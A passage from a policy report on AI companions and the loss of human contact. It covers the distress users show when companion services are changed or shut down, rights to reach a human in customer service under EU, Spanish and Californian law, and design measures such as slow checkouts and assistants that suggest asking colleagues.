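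The most direct remedy for lost contact is to require companions to help users meet people. A companion could ask about a friend the user had mentioned, offer to find a lunch club or, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, join in activities with family and friends. An app with many lonely users could also introduce them to one another, an option suggested by the trial in which first-year students texted each other. Such introductions would carry risks of fraud and abuse and would need moderators. A company could satisfy a badly written rule by mentioning lunch clubs in every conversation, so regulators should ask how many users went to one.

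### When the companion disappears

Any rule that removes a companion affects people already attached to it. On the day the Chinese Measures took effect, the country's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, closed the features that let users build their own characters, after giving ten days' notice. Some parents were relieved, but Just Security reports that some users were mourning characters they had modelled on dead relatives or partners, and that others were angry about losing a companion they had come to see as a lover.

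*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) compiles 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended an AI companion that people were using. In 11 cases, a service, character or model disappeared. The others included limits on how much people could talk, restrictions on topics such as romance, and changes to the underlying model. Safety or legal compliance was a reason in 15 cases, commercial trouble in 11, and technical development in 5. Measures meant to protect users are therefore a common cause of this harm.

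The researchers rated each case on four risks that a company could assess in advance:

| Risk | What makes it high | Cases rated high, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | Users lose something that sustained the relationship | 22 |
| Population vulnerability | The change directly affects children, people with health conditions or similar groups | 9 |
| Communication deficit | Users don't get adequate information beforehand | 20 |
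| Transition-support deficit | Users get no practical help, such as a copy of their conversations | 22 |

They then analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from forums connected with 19 of the cases. Software estimated how often people expressed loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts, and scored the language of grief. For each case, the statistical model had roughly this form:

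**Expected level = usual level + existing trend + changes linked to comparison forums + jump at the disruption + later change in trend**

Suppose 4 percent of posts in a forum normally express stress, and the model uses the existing trend and comparison forums to predict 4.3 percent on the day of a shutdown. If the actual figure is 5.3 percent, the jump is one percentage point above the prediction. The comparison forums, which covered films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, help account for events that upset everyone.

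Across the cases, users immediately expressed more anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts, and their language of grief became more intense. Several measures, including loneliness and suicidal expression, rose more when users lost something that had sustained the relationship. Lack of practical help was also linked to worse reactions on several measures.

These results probably make the typical change look worse than it is. The researchers included a case only if there was a documented negative reaction, unless a companion had disappeared or become inaccessible, so some distress was guaranteed. Upset people who rarely post at other times may also have joined the forums, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if no regular user felt worse. The data stop 14 days after each disruption, so they can't show whether people recovered, found another companion or started seeing their friends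 again.

Do and colleagues review smaller studies that offer clearer guidance. When the companion app Soulmate closed, Banks collected responses from 58 users, many of whom described the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who were warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than people whose interaction ended suddenly, and the difference was greatest among the most attached participants.

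China's Article 20 requires advance notice when a service ends, or a prompt announcement if that is impossible, but it sets no minimum notice period. Article 16 gives users the right to copy their chat history, which is useful but doesn't let them continue the conversation. Neither article requires a farewell conversation, a gradual reduction or help in finding other support. For a device like Perch, that help could include telling the relative who gets the daily report, since they may need to start phoning the user again.

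Bankruptcy is a harder case because the company may have no money left to help its users. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December it said that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval. It said the service would keep running and user data would transfer with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general had tried to block a sale of users' chats. Continuity conflicts with privacy here, because a companion can still remember its user after a sale only if the buyer gets that user's data. Regulators could require companies to build an export tool and set money aside for an orderly closure while they are still solvent.

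### Adult choice and the loss of support

The objection that adults may choose their own company is strongest against rules that take away something users want. It hardly applies to rules on exit, honest advertising or notice of closure, which leave users free to keep using the software. A ban on inducing dependence in adults falls in between. Just Security favours such a ban for the United States, preferably at federal level, but accepts that what is harmless comfort for one person may be dependency for another, and that regulators will struggle to tell the two apart.

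China's first draft of its rules on AI companions would have banned services that simulate family relationships for older users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The final Measures dropped this ban and encourage companionship services for older people. A widow who finds comfort in an imitation of her husband's voice may be avoiding her neighbours, or she may talk to it for ten minutes before going out to meet them, and a ban would treat both cases alike.

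Regulators can reduce the loss of support by treating new and existing users differently. They could require companion software to be less relationship-seeking with people who sign up after a certain date, and give current users a long transition with the option of keeping the companion they know. That would protect fewer people from attachment in the short term, but it would avoid pushing current users towards worse products. Smaller companion apps kept running in China after Doubao and Qwen closed their characters, and someone who has just lost a companion of two years may find it easier to download one of those apps than to ring a friend she has not spoken to in that time.

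## Requirements to keep a person within reach

A bank customer who wants to talk to a person may be able to reach only a chatbot, and rules on AI companions do not help her. Lawmakers in Europe and California have begun to give some customers a right to reach a member of staff. These rights are strongest in customer service, where most people have little contact to lose. In personal care, where automation could deprive someone of hours of company a week, the Council of Europe has only recommended such a right.

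### Who can insist on a person

The European Union gives consumers who buy financial services at a distance, for example online, a right to deal with a person. Under *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2011/83/EU* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), better known as Directive 2023/2673, the right applies when a company uses online tools such as chatbots to explain what it sells. Before signing a contract, consumers can use the right free of charge and during business hours. After signing, they can use it only in justified cases, such as a renewal or major difficulties. The right has applied since 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023).

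When a contract leads to a series of transactions, the right applies only to the initial agreement, so it covers opening an account but not deposits or withdrawals. It would not help a confused man withdrawing his savings, though a clerk who knew him might. Many mortgages, investments and insurance policies also appear to fall outside the right, because other EU laws already regulate how companies explain them.

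Spain's customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025), goes much further. It covers basic services such as energy, water, transport and post, though banks and telephone companies mainly follow their own sectors' rules. It also covers any other company with at least 250 workers, turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Customers can ask for a person at any point in an automated call or chat, and companies must answer 95 percent of these requests within three minutes on average. The service is free, and calling it may not cost more than an ordinary call. Disabled people and those aged 65 or over get priority on the telephone. Monlex, a Spanish law firm, gives 28 December 2026 as the deadline for companies to adapt.

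California's law is weaker. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), requires companies with national revenue above $500 million to make a good-faith effort either to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. Customers can't sue, and hospitals are exempt for almost everything to do with patients. The first version, which the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced in January, would have required companies to provide a person within five minutes. Connaught Telegraph's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) reports that new rules in Ireland let people ask for a person when shopping by telephone.

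The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. In *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), its Parliamentary Assembly proposed guidelines that would recognise the right of older and disabled people to choose human contact instead of a robot when receiving care. The Assembly can't create such a right itself. The Council of Europe Committee of Ministers (2017), which represents governments, replied in October. It noted the idea and asked a steering committee to consider the Assembly's concerns during a 2018 review of its policy on older people.

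| | EU directive | Spanish law | Californian law | Council of Europe proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | Consumers buying some financial services at a distance | Customers of basic services and large companies | Californian customers of very large companies | Nobody yet; meant for older and disabled people |
| When it applies | Before the contract, and afterwards in justified cases | At any point in an automated call or chat | During business hours, on request | While receiving care |
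| Time limit | None | Three minutes for 95% of requests, on average | 15 minutes, or an appointment | None |
| Cost to use | Free before the contract | Free, apart from an ordinary call charge | Not specified | Not specified |
| Start | 19 June 2026 | 28 December 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not binding |

The explanatory report for the 2017 proposal, also from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, suggests that robots should do only routine care jobs, leaving emotional and intimate tasks to people. This division could fail the people it is meant to protect, because carers and clients often talk during the routine jobs. A dispenser can take over the routine job of bringing a woman her tablets, but the carer who brings them may be the only person she sees that day. A right to some of the carer's time, however the carer spent it, would protect her better.

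### Human review and human contact

A right to have a person review a decision is different from a right to human contact. The explanatory report quotes a draft data protection convention under which no one should be subject to a significant, fully automated decision without having their views considered. It separately proposes a "right to meaningful human contact" to protect people's well-being and prevent them from losing social and emotional skills.

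Suppose software rejects a widow's application for help with her heating bills, and she objects through an online form. An official reads her papers, sees that the software wrongly counted her late husband's pension, and reverses the decision. She learns the result by email. A person has reviewed her case carefully, but she has not spoken to anyone. If she had instead phoned a helpline and talked to a friendly clerk who had no power to change the decision, she would have had human contact but no review.

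Under Spanish law, a customer who complains must get a reasoned answer within 15 working days, which can come by letter. The customer also has a right to personal attention, which requires someone to answer in real time, though the exchange may be typed. A clerk who copied each reply from a chatbot might still comply, much as some students pass on answers from ChatGPT when a classmate asks for help.

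When the widow's application fails, human review matters more to her than conversation, because she needs to heat her home. But a government could guarantee human review of every automated decision and still close every public counter. Anyone concerned about isolation should therefore check whether a promise of "human oversight" or "human intervention" requires anyone to talk to the person affected.

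### How much contact each measure could protect

The rights in force aim to get customers' problems solved, and a good call centre solves them quickly. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the state's bill, complains that chatbots waste time on problems an actual person could resolve in five minutes. A company that cut the call to two minutes would serve the law's purpose even better, while providing less contact. Some invented cases show how much the measures differ:

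| Measure | Contact it protects | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Right to reach customer service | Two 6-minute calls a month | 2.4 |
| Assistant that suggests asking a colleague | One 10-minute conversation in each of 48 working weeks | 8 |
| Slow checkout | Two 5-minute conversations a week | 8.7 |
| Keeping a daily care visit | 30 minutes a day | 183 |

The care visit provides about 75 times as much contact as the calls. Brownlee's right against social deprivation is based on a person's need for a minimum of company, and people are also much more likely to depend on a carer than on an electricity supplier to meet that need. Customer-service rights may still be valuable for other reasons, such as helping people get a refund or understand a loan.

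### Staffed alternatives that people can find

A staffed service is of little use to people who can't find it. A company can keep a telephone line open but hide the number behind six pages of automated help, then cite the low call volume as a reason to close the line. Designers can check for this by asking people to complete the same task through the automated help and through a staff member, and counting the steps and minutes each takes.

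Spain's law requires companies to offer a person from the main menu. California's requires the chatbot or telephone line to recognise ordinary requests for a person, and requires companies with a telephone line to display its number clearly on their websites. The EU directive lists three manipulative design practices for governments to tackle, including giving some choices more prominence than others, but governments need only tackle one of the three. A country could therefore let a bank offer a large button for the chatbot and a faint link for the telephone, unless the design broke the directive's general ban on manipulating customers.

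Public services may need to offer a counter as an alternative to software. A Spanish law on Catalonia's public administration (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) bars offices from ever making appointments compulsory. People who can't use the booking website, or who didn't plan a visit, can therefore walk in. The rule doesn't stop the authorities from closing the nearest office, however.

Waiting times matter as much as visibility. The Californian analysis cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 percent said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. But only 16 percent of those would wait 11 minutes or more. If companies routinely used the full 15 minutes that California allows, many customers who wanted a person would probably give up.

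No one can measure the full effects of the Spanish and Californian laws yet, because companies do not have to comply until the end of the year. Spain requires companies to publish annual audits of service quality, which should show how quickly they answer, but not whether customers have more human contact. Researchers could find out by asking people in California and a neighbouring state, before and after January, whom they spoke to the previous day. They would need a very large sample, since the expected change is only a few minutes a month.

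### Slow checkouts

A slow checkout is a staffed till for customers who want to chat. The Dutch supermarket chain Jumbo introduced one in 2019, called the *kletskassa*, or "chat checkout". Customers in a hurry can use another till.

In the Starbucks experiment, a brief chat with the barista increased customers' sense of belonging, which gives some reason to expect benefits from a slow checkout. But the researchers told those customers to chat, whereas people at a slow checkout would have to choose to. Some lonely customers might avoid a till that seems to mark them as lonely. A sign saying "No hurry at this till" would probably put off fewer of them than one about loneliness.

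A shop should also count conversations across all its tills, because customers may have less contact overall if it opens one slow checkout and replaces six ordinary tills with machines, even if the slow checkout is popular. A fair trial would open slow checkouts in a random half of a chain's shops, keep the number of ordinary tills the same, and ask customers about their conversations that week, including those outside the shop.

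### Care technology that frees time for people

Suppose lifting equipment saves six hours of staff work a day in a home with 30 residents. If the home keeps all its staff, each resident could have 12 more minutes of company. If the manager uses the saving to cut an eight-hour shift, the remaining staff have two hours less to spare than before, or four minutes less per resident.

Designers can't make that decision for the home, but whoever pays for care can influence it. A council could buy the equipment on condition that total staff hours don't fall, or set a minimum number of minutes with a carer for each resident. Minutes are easier to check, but a carer might spend them filling in forms beside the bed, so the council could also ask residents and relatives whether anyone had stopped to talk. Designers could help by making equipment that doesn't need someone to watch a screen the whole time.

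### Assistants that suggest asking someone else

An AI assistant could also direct users to other people for ordinary tasks. It might give a worker three ideas for a presentation, then suggest trying the best one on a colleague. When helping with a recipe, it might mention that a relative could have a family version. The participants who gave up AI assistants for two weeks asked colleagues and relatives for this kind of help.

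Suggestions to contact another person would be most useful where that person can add something. In the experiment by Chow and colleagues, AI reduced workers' interest in asking colleagues mainly when the task was brainstorming or checking work, so those are sensible places to start. Asking a colleague for a simple fact, such as the date of a public holiday, would waste both people's time. A suggestion may also fail if the colleague just asks a chatbot, or hurt the user if it mentions a mother who has died.

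To remain useful, an assistant should answer the question first, suggest asking a person only rarely, and let users turn these suggestions off. People often ask software because it is midnight, or because they have already asked their manager twice that day. If an assistant withheld an answer until they had tried a person, they would be infuriated and soon switch to a rival. Someone using it to prepare for a difficult conversation may need no suggestion at all.

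Answering questions also takes colleagues' time. If 200 workers each ask one extra 10-minute question a week, their colleagues spend about 33 hours answering. Some of those conversations may prevent mistakes or help a new employee make friends, while others may disrupt someone's work. A company could measure these effects by turning suggestions on for half its teams and comparing conversations, finished work and how interrupted people felt. It should assign whole teams, because a worker without the feature may still have to answer questions from one who has it.

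### Who pays, and who has to be sociable

Companies may recover the cost of keeping staff through higher prices, including for customers who never ask for a person. The cost depends heavily on how strict the rule is. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the five-minute limit in the bill's first version too rigid. Demand can also jump suddenly. An energy company might get 40 requests for a person in an ordinary hour and 200 just after a power cut, so a strict three-minute limit would require it to keep many extra staff ready. California's appointment option avoids much of this cost, and a customer who wants a proper explanation may prefer a call at an agreed time.

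Lawmakers also narrowed the Californian bill. CalChamber (2026), which led a coalition of business groups, had complained that an earlier draft covered even free services. The final version excludes free versions of services that people can pay to upgrade. Companies therefore don't have to provide staff for millions of people who pay them nothing, but someone who can afford only the free version has no right to reach a person.

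Leaving staffed service to the market is risky because each customer's choice affects the others. A counter that costs €300 a day costs €3 per visit when 100 people use it and €30 when 10 do. As customers move to an app, the case for closing the counter gets stronger, although the remaining ten may be the people who need it most. A legal requirement can keep it open, but if use falls far enough, a weekly mobile branch or a volunteer who visits people at home would provide more company for the same money.

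Staff may also object to being used as a remedy for loneliness. Chatting with customers is work, and a cashier who has been cheerful for seven hours may have little energy left for her own friends. An employer could ask for volunteers to run a slow checkout, rotate them, and let them end a conversation with a rude customer. It would also have to stop judging them by how many items they scan. Spain requires training for staff who deal with vulnerable customers, which should help, but a trained call-centre worker still has no extra time to talk if her manager expects her to finish each call in four minutes.

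Many users prefer to deal with machines, and the rights described here allow them to. A man with a stammer can keep using his banking app, while his neighbour asks for a person. Designers could have the software ask each user once and remember the answer, as long as the user can easily change it. A rule that forced everyone to speak to staff would create some human contact, but much of it would be with people who didn't want it.
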